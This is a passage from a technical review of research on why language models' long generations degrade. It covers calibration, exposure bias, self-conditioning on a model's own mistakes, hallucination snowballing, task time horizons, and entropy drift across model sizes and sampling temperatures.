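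The extreme case is a wrong answer that every sample shares. Althoubi describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues took 15 samples per question and used a measure of disagreement to try to separate wrong answers from right ones. When the samples disagreed in meaning, the measure ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 88% of the time. When the samples were unanimously wrong, it did so only 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A calibrated model can still make a few such errors among its near-certain answers, and further sampling will not reveal which answers those are.

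### How far the result reaches

Every question in the tests of base models had one short correct answer, so researchers could sort samples into groups and check the largest one. Two continuations of a story can differ in many ways without either being wrong, so there is no obvious way to group them that would turn agreement into a probability of being correct. Reports and biographies do contain claims that are true or false, but the calibration of such claims within a long text must be tested separately.

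Even for short answers, the theory covers only the largest group. In the Australian capital example, it does not imply that an answer with a 22% share is right 22% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues explain that calibration for all groups at once would require a far larger family of corrections, which a model could not be expected to learn.

The theory also predicts that base models are calibrated against the answers found in text like their training text, where a shared misconception may be the usual answer. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions. Prompts must also resemble training text, so the results are limited evidence about a base model that receives a question without the five examples.

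Calibration also depends on the sampling temperature. When all answers are single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns shares of 70% and 30% into about 84% and 16%. The most common answer stays the same and is right as often as before, so a model that was calibrated becomes overconfident. However, Lamb et al. (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that a well-chosen temperature improved semantic calibration on question-answering datasets. Calibration measured at temperature 1 is therefore weak evidence of calibration at the lower temperatures that many people use.

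Short answers are also less likely to contain the errors that spoil long texts. If each token has a 1% chance of being a stray, most 200-token passages will contain at least one, but about 95% of five-token answers will contain none. The few spoiled answers would mostly form small groups of their own and barely change the largest group's share. A base model could therefore be well calibrated on all four collections of questions and still write long passages that nearly always contain a flaw.

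## Do models predict worse after their own text than after human text?

According to the exposure-bias view, a model predicts worse after its own text than after human text, so its mistakes become more frequent as a passage goes on. According to the imperfect-learning view, the errors it makes after human text are enough to explain the flaws in the text it generates. Comparing a model's predictions after the two kinds of text therefore helps decide between the views.

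### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers cannot make this comparison with log loss alone. Log loss scores a prediction against the next token a human wrote, and no such token exists when the model wrote the prefix. They need a substitute, such as human raters, a second model that stands in for the true distribution, or a task whose correct answer a program can calculate.

The two prefixes should be the same length, because more context usually makes the next token easier to predict, though a very long context can make a particular detail harder to find. They should also share a topic. If a model starts a biography and drifts into football results, predicting what comes next is a different task from predicting the rest of a human-written biography.

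How well a model predicts also depends on how predictable the continuation is. A fourth copy of a sentence is easy to predict after three copies, but even a perfect predictor would be unsure what follows a garbled paragraph. A fair test therefore measures how far each prediction falls short of the best possible one for the same prefix.

### Swapping human and model prefixes

He, Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), later published as *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2021). They trained a transformer on Wikipedia with teacher forcing. To keep the topic fixed, they gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, followed by 20 to 60 tokens of either human text or the model's own plain sample. The model then wrote another 20 tokens, which the researchers scored for overlap with human text and for variety.

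Human prefixes raised the scores by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow with the length of the prefix. The measure could detect the effect of a bad prefix, since shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered the overlap score by about 6% with 20 shuffled tokens and 10% with 60. This drop shrank as the model kept writing, so the model was recovering from the bad start.

Overlap scores don't show whether a continuation fits its own prefix, so the researchers also compared next-token probabilities directly. They used a 16-layer model in place of human writers and trained a 4-layer model on text sampled from it. This let them calculate the correct probabilities after any prefix, including a flawed one. The 4-layer model's predictions were 1% to 3% further from the correct probabilities after its own text than after the 16-layer model's text on one standard measure, and at most 1%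 further on another. After shuffled text, they were almost 90% further away on the first measure.

Human raters agreed, scoring continuations of human prefixes higher than continuations of model prefixes. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.02 to 0.04 points for quality and 0.11 to 0.13 points for consistency with the context, although flaws in the model's prefix could themselves lower the consistency rating. Neither gap clearly widened with length.

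He et al. also explain why a large effect would be surprising. Suppose a language consists of two-word texts in which each word is A or B with equal probability. A model that begins with A 90% of the time, and predicts badly only after A, would have an average error 1.8 times as large on its own text as on real text. But poor predictions after A suggest that A was rare in training, and a model trained on log loss should then begin with A less often than real text does. Severe exposure bias would require a model to frequently generate contexts that were rare in its training data.

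This evidence favours the imperfect-learning view, with some caveats. The small model was a poor copy of its author, with a perplexity on Wikipedia of 84 against 24, yet its own prefixes added almost nothing to its error. However, as the researchers point out, a word-frequency model would pass their test, because its predictions are equally poor after any prefix. The model with a 1% chance of stray tokens would pass too. The prefixes were also never much longer than 100 tokens. In the synthetic experiment, the "true author" was a network of the same design as the model trained to imitate it, which may have made the author's behaviour after odd prefixes unusually easy to learn.

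### Translation outside the training domain

A translation system's own mistakes do more damage when the material is unfamiliar. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) trained German–English systems on medical text and tested them on medical text and four other kinds, including film subtitles and the Koran. Annotators looked for hallucinations, meaning translations that were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, such as "Do not drive or use machines" for a Koran verse about not listening to deniers. They found hallucinations in 1% to 2% of medical translations and 33% to 35% of the others.

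To find out why a system continues such a sentence, Wang and Sennrich measured the probability it gave to each token of the correct translation and to each token of a random medical sentence of the same length. On unfamiliar sources, the correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens, and after that the two were about equally probable. A translation that began wrongly could therefore continue wrongly with almost no loss of probability. On medical sources, the correct translation had a much larger advantage in the first few tokens, so hallucinations rarely started.

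Wang and Sennrich then applied minimum risk training, in which the system generates several translations of a sentence and learns to favour those closest to the human translation. Hallucinations on unfamiliar material fell from 35% to 29% for one system and from 33% to 26% for another, while BLEU scores on medical text hardly changed. They conclude that exposure bias partly causes the hallucinations.

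The improvement is ambiguous in the same way as the gains from MIXER, because minimum risk training changes both the prefixes and the training objective. The probability measurements are also ambiguous. The random medical sentences were ordinary human English of the kind the system had trained on, so the English prefix was a familiar kind of text. The system made poor use of the German source and relied on the English prefix instead. It had failed to learn how the two fit together on new material, and this failure then harmed its output when it generated from its own prefixes.

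### Measuring the excess error

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, reached the opposite conclusion from He and colleagues. They compared GPT-2's predictions with those of an "oracle", a model that stands in for the true distribution. The error at each position is the average extra log loss from using GPT-2's probabilities in place of the oracle's, when the oracle supplies the next token. Let ε be the average error per position after human prefixes, and R the total error over l positions of text that GPT-2 generated itself. Then

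excess accumulated error = 100% × (R − lε) / (lε)

If ε is 0.2 nats per token, a steady error rate gives a total of 20 nats over 100 tokens. A measured total of 30 nats would be an excess of 50%. The formula subtracts the error the model would make anyway, so it isolates the effect of changing the prefixes. A model that writes badly still scores zero if its error is the same after its own text as after human text.

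Arora and colleagues gave the smallest GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of 20,000 Wikipedia passages and let it continue each one up to a length of 512 tokens. The excess was positive for every way of choosing tokens that they tested. The repetition score below is higher when more four-token sequences recur.

| Method | Excess error | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 24.75% | 0.16 |
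| Top-k sampling, k = 100 | 35.37% | 0.17 |
| Plain sampling | 39.37% | 0.19 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.94 | 48.71% | 0.22 |
| Greedy search | 60.96% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 69.72% | 0.81 |

They describe the total error as growing almost with the square of the length, as the theory of exposure bias predicts, but the growth is far below the worst case. For a 400-token text, Ross and Bagnell's bound of εT² allows a total error 400 times what a steady error rate would produce, while GPT-2's total was less than twice that baseline.

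Across sampling methods, the excess follows repetition much more closely than it follows the number of unlikely tokens. Sampling at a temperature of 1.2 produces more unlikely tokens than plain sampling but gave the smallest excess, while top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens and gave a larger one. This pattern also fits poorly with the usual explanation that an unlikely token leads the model into unfamiliar text. The formula may mostly be measuring what happens once GPT-2 starts to repeat itself.

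The oracle is the weakest part of the experiment. It was another GPT-2 that the researchers had trained further on Wikipedia, and it had no more training on flawed prefixes than the model it was used to evaluate. Their predictions may differ more after a strange prefix even if the oracle's are wrong. The topic may also have shifted. GPT-2 was trained on general web pages and its text could drift towards their style, while an oracle specialised in Wikipedia would predict something else.

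These differences may explain why plain sampling produced an excess of 39% here and a few percent at most in the earlier synthetic test. Arora and colleagues used much longer texts and an error measure with no upper limit, so a few very poor predictions can dominate the average. He and colleagues knew the true probabilities exactly and used distances that have a maximum. Their estimate is more trustworthy for short passages, but it doesn't show what happens after several hundred tokens.

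Arora and colleagues found that, across different lengths of text, GPT-2's loss on human writing had a correlation of 0.9997 with its error after human prefixes, but only 0.40 with its error per token on its own text. A low loss on human writing is therefore a poor guide to how a model behaves when it generates text.

### Planted errors and self-conditioning

No oracle is needed when a task's correct answer can be calculated. Sinha and colleagues give a model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first word is "alarm" (88) and the second is "coach" (−31), the correct answers are 88 and then 57. The model needs no outside knowledge or plan, and every turn is about equally difficult.

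The researchers tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and told them to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A 50% chance corresponds to an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn.

A wrong total makes every later total wrong, even if the model adds perfectly afterward. Sinha and colleagues therefore scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its previous answer. This accuracy also fell as the task went on. The models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly when they did each separately, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of a total.

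The fall in accuracy could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose how many of these were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers are correct, any loss since the first turn comes from length. Any further loss when some are wrong comes from the planted errors, since the length stays the same.

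Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. This further drop reflects self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. Length had much less effect on larger models. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

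Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not self-condition, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. They also point out that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models' new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

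Gemma 3 models that were asked to reason step by step, but had not learned to do so by reinforcement learning, still self-conditioned. Instructions to check earlier answers helped at first, but the checks used up the context window and introduced new errors. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on older turns.

The researchers also read records of failed attempts by AI agents at household, shopping and research tasks. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the set of tasks, resembled self-conditioning. These figures are rough because each step in such tasks is harder to judge.

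A model can self-condition even if it predicts perfectly. Suppose half of all arithmetic worksheets come from careful people, who get 1% of sums wrong, and half from careless people, who get 20% wrong. The chance that the first sum is wrong is 10.5%. If it is wrong, the writer is probably careless, and the chance that the second is wrong rises to 19%. A perfect model of these worksheets would show the same rise after an error in its own output. Sinha and colleagues relatedly compare self-conditioning with the useful ability to learn from examples in a prompt, since both come from predicting a likely continuation.

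However, this inference cannot by itself make errors more frequent over time. A perfect model's mistakes would cluster in some worksheets, but the average error rate would stay at 10.5% from the first sum to the last. One possible cause of a rising rate is that a model makes its first mistake because it has not learned to do the step reliably, then makes more because it conditions on its own prefix and continues as if a careless person had written the page.

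These results may not carry over to base models, because Sinha and colleagues tested only chat assistants that had been through post-training (the further training that follows next-token prediction). If reinforcement learning reduces the tendency to continue the context, base models might self-condition more than these assistants. But the training stages before it could also have changed how a model treats its own earlier answers. The experiment is strong evidence that a neural network's own mistakes can make it perform worse, but weaker evidence about how much this affects ordinary text from a base model.

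### Which part of a long task fails

Keeping a running total takes several abilities, so a lower score could come from a failure in any of them. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored them separately in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to increase a counter by one, add the two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before. The model's real answers stayed in its context. Serval ran the task 20 times on each of two machines.

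The counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either machine. The error rate for processing the current record stayed fairly steady, at 0.4% to 0.5% per step on the first machine. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse. On the first machine, the risk of a first error rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Much of that rise came from harder questions. Codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier could return only late in the task, and the model often missed them. When a code had appeared 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed it no more often in the second half than in the first. False alarms on new codes increased from 1 in 3,860 to 39 in 3,740, perhaps because the model had more old codes to confuse them with. Anyone comparing only early and late error rates would have wrongly attributed much of the rise to the effect of the model's own text.

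Serval also looked at steps that followed an entirely correct history. Duplicate errors still became more frequent, rising from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385 later steps on one machine, with similar figures on the other. Self-conditioning cannot explain this increase, but five late errors per machine are too few to measure how large it is.

The counter failed in a different way. When Serval changed one of the model's counter values to ten above the correct one, the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It performed the next step correctly, but on a wrong number, and nothing in the context led it to check. This resembles the chain of zeros and ones, where one mistake reverses everything that follows. When a reminder of the true value came before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

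Text that the model had not written could also cause errors. An irrelevant block of text before each record made the counter fail in every run. Worse predictions late in a long context are therefore not enough to identify exposure bias, even when the task stays simple.

### False explanations after a wrong answer

In prose, one false statement can lead to others that support it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether a US senator with a certain background had ever existed, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Both models usually answered "Yes" or "No" in their first token, before generating any reasoning. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and every wrong answer came with a justification.

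GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9,685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677. Averaged over the three sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when the researchers asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Rates varied a good deal between tasks, with ChatGPT rejecting 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its false factors.

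These models could therefore often have avoided the second error, but the first error led them into it. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing and think exposure bias is the likely cause. However, the two questions were not equally hard, since judging a proposed factor is easier than explaining a wrong answer, particularly when no true explanation exists. Every claim the models checked was also false, so a model that generally tended to say no would have appeared good at spotting its errors.

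The first error had a different cause, since a transformer does too little computation per token to answer many of these questions immediately. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced error rates to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. When shown the false claims behind its remaining errors separately, GPT-4 still rejected about 95% of them. Reasoning first therefore made snowballing much rarer without making GPT-4 better at abandoning a mistake it had already written.

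This result calls for the same caution as the worksheets, because a person who has just written that a number is not prime will usually go on to defend the claim, and a good model of human writing would do the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest training on examples in which a writer gives a wrong answer, admits it and corrects it. They tested only two models, both chat assistants, so their percentages are weak evidence of how often a base model snowballs. They expect the problem to extend to open-ended writing, but did not test this.

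### What remains of the exponential argument

LeCun's formula gives the chance of success after t steps as pᵗ, where p is the accuracy per step. It assumes that p is constant and that no error can be repaired. In the running-total task, accuracy fell over the turns, so the formula would overestimate success. But models also recovered from shuffled prefixes, and thinking models ignored earlier wrong answers, which the formula doesn't allow for and which would make its estimate too low.

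The formula fits reasoning models less well. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could complete in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four, while DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100. Both models generate text one token at a time, and R1 generates far more of it, so R1 should have done worse if each extra token added another chance of fatal error. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy. Under the formula's assumptions, that would require an error rate of at most about one in 9,800 steps.

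AI agents now attempt much longer tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities in work relevant to AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. If each doubling also doubles the number of steps, pᵗ requires the rate of fatal errors to halve every four months. It seems more likely that the agents also fix many of their mistakes, since they can run a program, read the error message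 and try again.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the measured horizon is 10 hours, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

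The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how many steps it involves. Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily with human time outside that range. If the risk of failure per minute of work were constant, a 30-minute task would carry fifteen times the risk of a 2-minute one.

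A more realistic theory would let the growth of errors depend on the task. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) relates this growth to how strongly distant parts of an output depend on each other. In its model, accumulated error has an upper bound when each token depends mainly on its neighbours, and a lower bound when dependencies stretch across the whole text. Majumdar places code in the first group and creative writing in the second, although a program can also fail because of a definition hundreds of lines earlier. In the same model, a perfect checker that corrects the output at intervals reduces the error.

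METR's results show a similar divide between work that a program can check and work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A base model writing a story has no program to check its work, and it lacks the tools and further training that help agents recover from mistakes.

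## Does uncertainty drift as a text grows, and does scale stop it?

A story has no correct answer to check, but researchers can measure how uncertain a model is at each step as it writes one. If the model matched human writing exactly, its average uncertainty at the 500th token of its own texts would equal its average log loss at the 500th token of human texts. A gap that widens with length is therefore a sign of miscalibration, and researchers can detect it without human raters or a second model to stand in for the truth.

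### What entropy calibration tests

A model p̂ is entropy calibrated if its entropy equals its log loss on human text:

E[−log p̂(text)] over texts from p̂ = E[−log p̂(text)] over texts from p*

where E is an average and p* is human writing. Cao and colleagues derive this from ordinary calibration. A classifier's confidence should match how often it is right, and in the same way a text generator's uncertainty should match the loss it incurs on real text. By the chain rule, both sides are sums over positions, so one can also compare them step by step.

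A model must pass this test to match human text, but the word-frequency model shows that passing is far from sufficient. The test can also miss errors that cancel out. If half of a model's texts are loops with entropy 1 nat per token too low, and the other half are nonsense with entropy 1 nat per token too high, the average is still correct.

### GPT-2 after 700 words

Braverman and colleagues applied the test to four models in 2019. They started each model from a piece of human text, let it continue by plain sampling, and averaged its uncertainty at the 700th word over more than 500 continuations. The table gives the results as perplexities. LSTMs are a kind of recurrent network.

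| Model and training text | Perplexity on human text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| LSTM, Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer, Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2, web pages | 23.7 | 61.2 |

GPT-2 had the lowest perplexity on human text and the largest gap, at ln(61.2/23.7), or 0.95 nats per word. However, differences in vocabulary and training text make the models' results hard to compare. The researchers used several New York Times articles as the human text because OpenAI had not published GPT-2's training or validation text. Holtzman and colleagues' figures for shorter passages show a similar pattern.

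The same paper works out how large the gap could get in a model that predicts human text well. Let ε be the model's excess log loss per word, T the length of the text and M the size of the vocabulary. The gap per word is then at most about

√(2εT) × ln M

With ε at 0.001 nats and a vocabulary of 50,000, the limit is 1.5 nats for texts of 10 words. For texts of 1,000 words it is 15 nats, which is too high to constrain anything, because even choosing words uniformly at random gives an entropy of only 10.8 nats per word.

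Braverman and colleagues also describe a model that comes close to this worst case. It writes exactly as people do, except that at each word it has a 1-in-T chance of switching permanently to random words. With T at 1,000, this chance raises its loss on human text by only about 0.001 nats per word. But the model will switch at some point in 63% of its 1,000-word texts, and on average 37% of the words will be random. If human text has an entropy of 3 nats per word, the model's text will average about 5.9.

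The permanent switch matters because stray tokens alone would not make uncertainty climb. If a model has a 1% chance of a stray token at every step and otherwise predicts perfectly, its earlier output does not change the error in its next prediction. A steady climb therefore means that later predictions depend on what the model has already written, which is part of the exposure-bias view. It does not show that later predictions are worse, the other part of that view, because the text itself may have become harder to predict.

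### How rare words could derail a text

Whether larger models drift less depends on what causes the drift. Cao and colleagues work through a simple case in which rare words cause it. Their imaginary model is trained on a text of m words and writes by drawing words at random, in proportion to how often each appeared in that text. It writes normally as long as every word in its context appeared at least twice in training. Once it writes a word that appeared only once, it derails, and its entropy is higher by a fixed amount C from then on.

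If q is the chance of writing such a word at each step, about qt of the texts have derailed by step t, as long as qt is small. The average entropy at step t is therefore

H_t ≈ H₀ + qtC

where H₀ is the entropy of normal writing. With q at 0.01% and C at 5 nats, the average entropy is half a nat higher by step 1,000. The excess added up over the whole text grows with the square of its length, as in Ross and Bagnell's worst case.

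The value of q is the number of words that occur exactly once in the training text, divided by m, the text's total number of words. If 50,000 words in a million-word training text occur exactly once, they make up 5% of the text, so the model writes one of them 5% of the time. Statisticians call this ratio the Good–Turing estimate and use it for the probability that the next word of real text will be one that the training text did not contain. It works because a long list of words seen once is a sign of many more still unseen.

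How fast q shrinks as m grows depends on how common rare words are. Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the word of rank i has a probability proportional to 1/i^α. A word is likely to occur exactly once in m words if its probability is somewhere near 1/m, which puts its rank near m^(1/α). The number of words at around that rank is also proportional to m^(1/α). Dividing by m gives

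q ∝ m^(1/α − 1)

Halving the chance of derailing takes eight times as much training text when α is 1.5 (an exponent of −1/3) and about 2,000 times as much when α is 1.1 (an exponent of about −0.09). When α is 1.1, new rare words keep appearing almost as fast as the additional text makes the old ones familiar.

Real language models do not draw words independently, and most ordinary words appear many thousands of times in their training data. Extending the argument to these models requires assuming that ideas and facts are distributed like words, so that the training data of larger models keeps adding new ones that appear only once. Cao and colleagues present this assumption as an intuition.

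### Nineteen base models

The experiment covered 19 base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 2 and Pythia families, ranging from about half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model received the first 128 tokens of a human text and continued it by plain sampling for up to 1,024 tokens. The texts were 5,000 Wikipedia articles, 5,000 stories from an online forum and 5,000 solutions to programming contests. For each model and type of text, the researchers subtracted the average log loss per token of the human version from the average entropy per generation step.

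The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the texts went on, while the entropy of the models' own texts rose. On Wikipedia articles and stories, entropy rose at about the same rate for large and small models, but on code it rose more slowly for larger models.

The points for each family fell close to a straight line on a plot of log error against log model size, and the slope of that line is the scaling exponent. An exponent of −0.5 would mean that a model 100 times larger has a tenth of the error. The newer families are Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

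| Type of text | α of word frequencies | Predicted exponent | Older families | Newer families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 0.92 | +0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

To cut the error tenfold, a model has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/a), where a is the absolute value of the exponent. For code in the newer families, this factor is 10^(1/0.35), or about 720, so a 72-billion-parameter model would need to grow to about 52 trillion parameters. For prose, it is 10^(1/0.13), or about 50 million, and the same model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters. In the older families, code would need a factor of 100,000, and no increase in size would help with prose.

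These are long extrapolations. The largest Qwen2.5 model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, and over that range an exponent of −0.13 cuts the error by a little under half. The factor for prose is also extremely sensitive to the fit, and would rise from 50 million to 10 billion if the exponent were −0.10. The best-supported finding is that prose improved slowly or not at all over the sizes tested, while code improved several times faster.

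The agreement with the theory is looser than it looks in the table. It rests on three datasets, and Cao and colleagues say that more are needed to establish the relationship. For prose, the two generations of models differ from each other about as much as they differ from the predictions. The positive prediction for Wikipedia should not be taken literally either, because the formula assumes an infinite vocabulary, whose probabilities cannot sum to one when α is below 1.

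Another mismatch is that the theory concerns the amount of training text, while the plots use the number of parameters. The two are interchangeable only if developers increase them in proportion. Pythia's developers trained every size of model on the same text, so the number of things seen only once is the same across that family. The developers of the other three families have not published their training details. Cao and colleagues suspect that the newer families scale better because their training ends with a phase of cleaner, less varied text, but testing this would require models trained on controlled mixtures.

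Larger models can write better even if the gap shrinks slowly. The researchers describe their text as higher quality, and their log loss and entropy are both lower. Because both numbers fall, the gap between them stays nearly the same. This counts somewhat against the imperfect-learning view but doesn't refute it. Fitting human text better should eventually bring a model's samples closer to it, but these measurements suggest that for prose this is a long way off. One possible reason is misspecification, in which no available model is exactly right.

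### Why other measurements find flat or falling entropy

Two later groups measured the same quantity in base models and did not find a rise. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had the base version of Llama-3.1-70B continue passages of web text. At a temperature of 1, the entropy stayed roughly flat as the text went on. It fell at lower temperatures and rose at a high one.

They traced this to how the model responds to surprise. The surprise of a token is the negative log of the probability that the model gave it. The researchers took a fixed context, added one token to it, and recorded how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it and S the token's surprise, the results roughly fit a line:

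(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

For the base model, β was close to zero, so entropy rose after tokens that were more surprising than expected and fell after tokens that were less surprising. For example, with a slope of 0.1 and a current entropy of 2 nats, the next entropy would be about 2.2 nats after a token with a surprise of 4 nats, and about 1.85 after one with a surprise of 0.5.

In plain sampling, the average surprise of the tokens equals the entropy, so rises and falls in entropy should cancel. At a low temperature, the model draws tokens that are less surprising on average than its unmodified probabilities imply, and its entropy falls. Later tokens are then less surprising too, which lowers the entropy further.

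The rule would keep uncertainty steady on average, but not within each text. A run of unlikely tokens can push a text's uncertainty up, and a run of likely ones can push it down. Cao and colleagues print excerpts from Qwen2.5-14B's Wikipedia continuations that show both extremes. One excerpt, with an entropy of 0.07 nats per token, is from an article about an episode of *The Office*. Low-entropy excerpts were generally either repetitive or copied from the training text. Excerpts at about 2.5 nats read well, while one at 7.6 nats is a string of broken web code and stray symbols.

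The flat curve is weaker evidence than the rising ones because G. and Lindsey used 20 continuations at each temperature, whereas the earlier study used 5,000 for each model and type of text. Variation among 20 texts could easily hide a slow rise. The two results may also be compatible if β is slightly above zero, because its effect would be too small to notice in one step but would add up over a thousand.

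Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that entropy usually falls as a text grows. They tested base and tuned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and got similar results with the OLMo 2 and Qwen families. They measured the branching factor, which is the exponential of the entropy per token and gives the effective number of choices at each step. It declined over the course of news stories, fiction and exam answers, and even when the prompt was a string of random characters.

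These researchers sampled with top-p truncation at 90% and calculated entropy after truncating. Truncation removes the least likely tokens at every step, so by the rule above it should make entropy fall, just as a low temperature does. The sampling method therefore probably explains the disagreement with the study of 19 models. As a text grows, uncertainty tends to rise slowly under plain sampling and fall under the truncated sampling that most people use.

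Yang and colleagues also replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then declined again as the model kept writing. The texts thus recovered, at least in their level of uncertainty and with truncation on, contrary to the simple theory of rare words, in which a derailed text never recovers. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that models recover from shuffled prefixes.

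### What lower entropy costs

Lowering the temperature can correct entropy that is too high. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that each step down reduced entropy but raised the log loss on human text. The temperature that made the two equal was about the same for large and small models, which may be why people use about as much truncation when sampling from large models as from small ones.

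A higher log loss means the model covers less of human writing. Suppose the right probabilities for three possible next words are 60%, 30% and 10%. A model that matches them exactly has an entropy and a log loss of 0.90 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the model's probabilities become about 78%, 20% and 2%. Its entropy falls to 0.59 nats, but its log loss rises to 1.02 because the third word still appears a tenth of the time and the model now gives it about a fifth of the right probability.

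This drawback is hard to avoid with any adjustment that treats each token separately. Base models' next-token predictions are already well calibrated after human prefixes, so the temperature that best fits human text is very close to 1. The excess entropy appears only in the models' own long texts, and a lower temperature reduces it by making every prediction overconfident, including those that were well calibrated.

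Truncation does even worse on log loss, because any text that contains a removed token gets zero probability and therefore infinite loss. If a rule removes 2% of the probability at each step and the model is calibrated, human writers choose a removed token at about 2% of positions. More than 98% of 200-token human passages would then contain at least one.

For many uses, accuracy matters more than variety. Yang and colleagues had base models reason step by step through science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Llama-3-70B answered 78.0% correctly at a temperature of 0.6 with top-p at 90%, and 63.5% with plain sampling. Llama-3.1-8B answered 54.0% correctly with the first settings and 37.0% with plain sampling. Variety is more important to someone who wants many different stories or who uses a model to write training data for another one.

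Truncation does not guarantee that a text stays good, either. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) made models write 16,000 tokens and had each stretch of the text judged separately. At a temperature of 1, texts began with scores of 4.8 to 5.2 out of 10 under every truncation rule and ended at about 2.5. The paper attributes such failures to small sampling errors that accumulate. But one of its rules typically left only one or two tokens to choose from, and texts written under that rule declined just as far. Forcing models to keep writing after they would have stopped may also have lowered the scores. The test compared sampling rules and was not designed to study base models in particular, so it is better evidence about truncation than about drift in entropy.

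Like lowering the temperature, instruction tuning reduced entropy and raised log loss in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 2 families. Some of the largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy instead of too much. Llama 3 was an exception because tuning seemed to increase its calibration error, but Cao and colleagues suspect a fault in how the software splits text into tokens for those models.

Yang and colleagues estimate that tuning cuts the number of effective choices, or branching factor, by a factor of two to five, and possibly by a factor of ten at the very start of an answer. In one series of models writing stories, supervised tuning on examples lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and preference tuning then lowered it to 2.17.

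Part of the reduction depends on whose text the model is reading. G. and Lindsey found that the tuned Llama-3.1-70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on web text. Tuned models were also more certain when reading their own answers than when reading other models' answers to the same questions. They found no such difference for the base version of OLMo-3 32B. A base model therefore seems to be about as certain when reading its own writing as when reading anyone else's, which suggests that any drift comes from the text's content, not from the model recognising the text as its own.

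### Raising whole texts to a power

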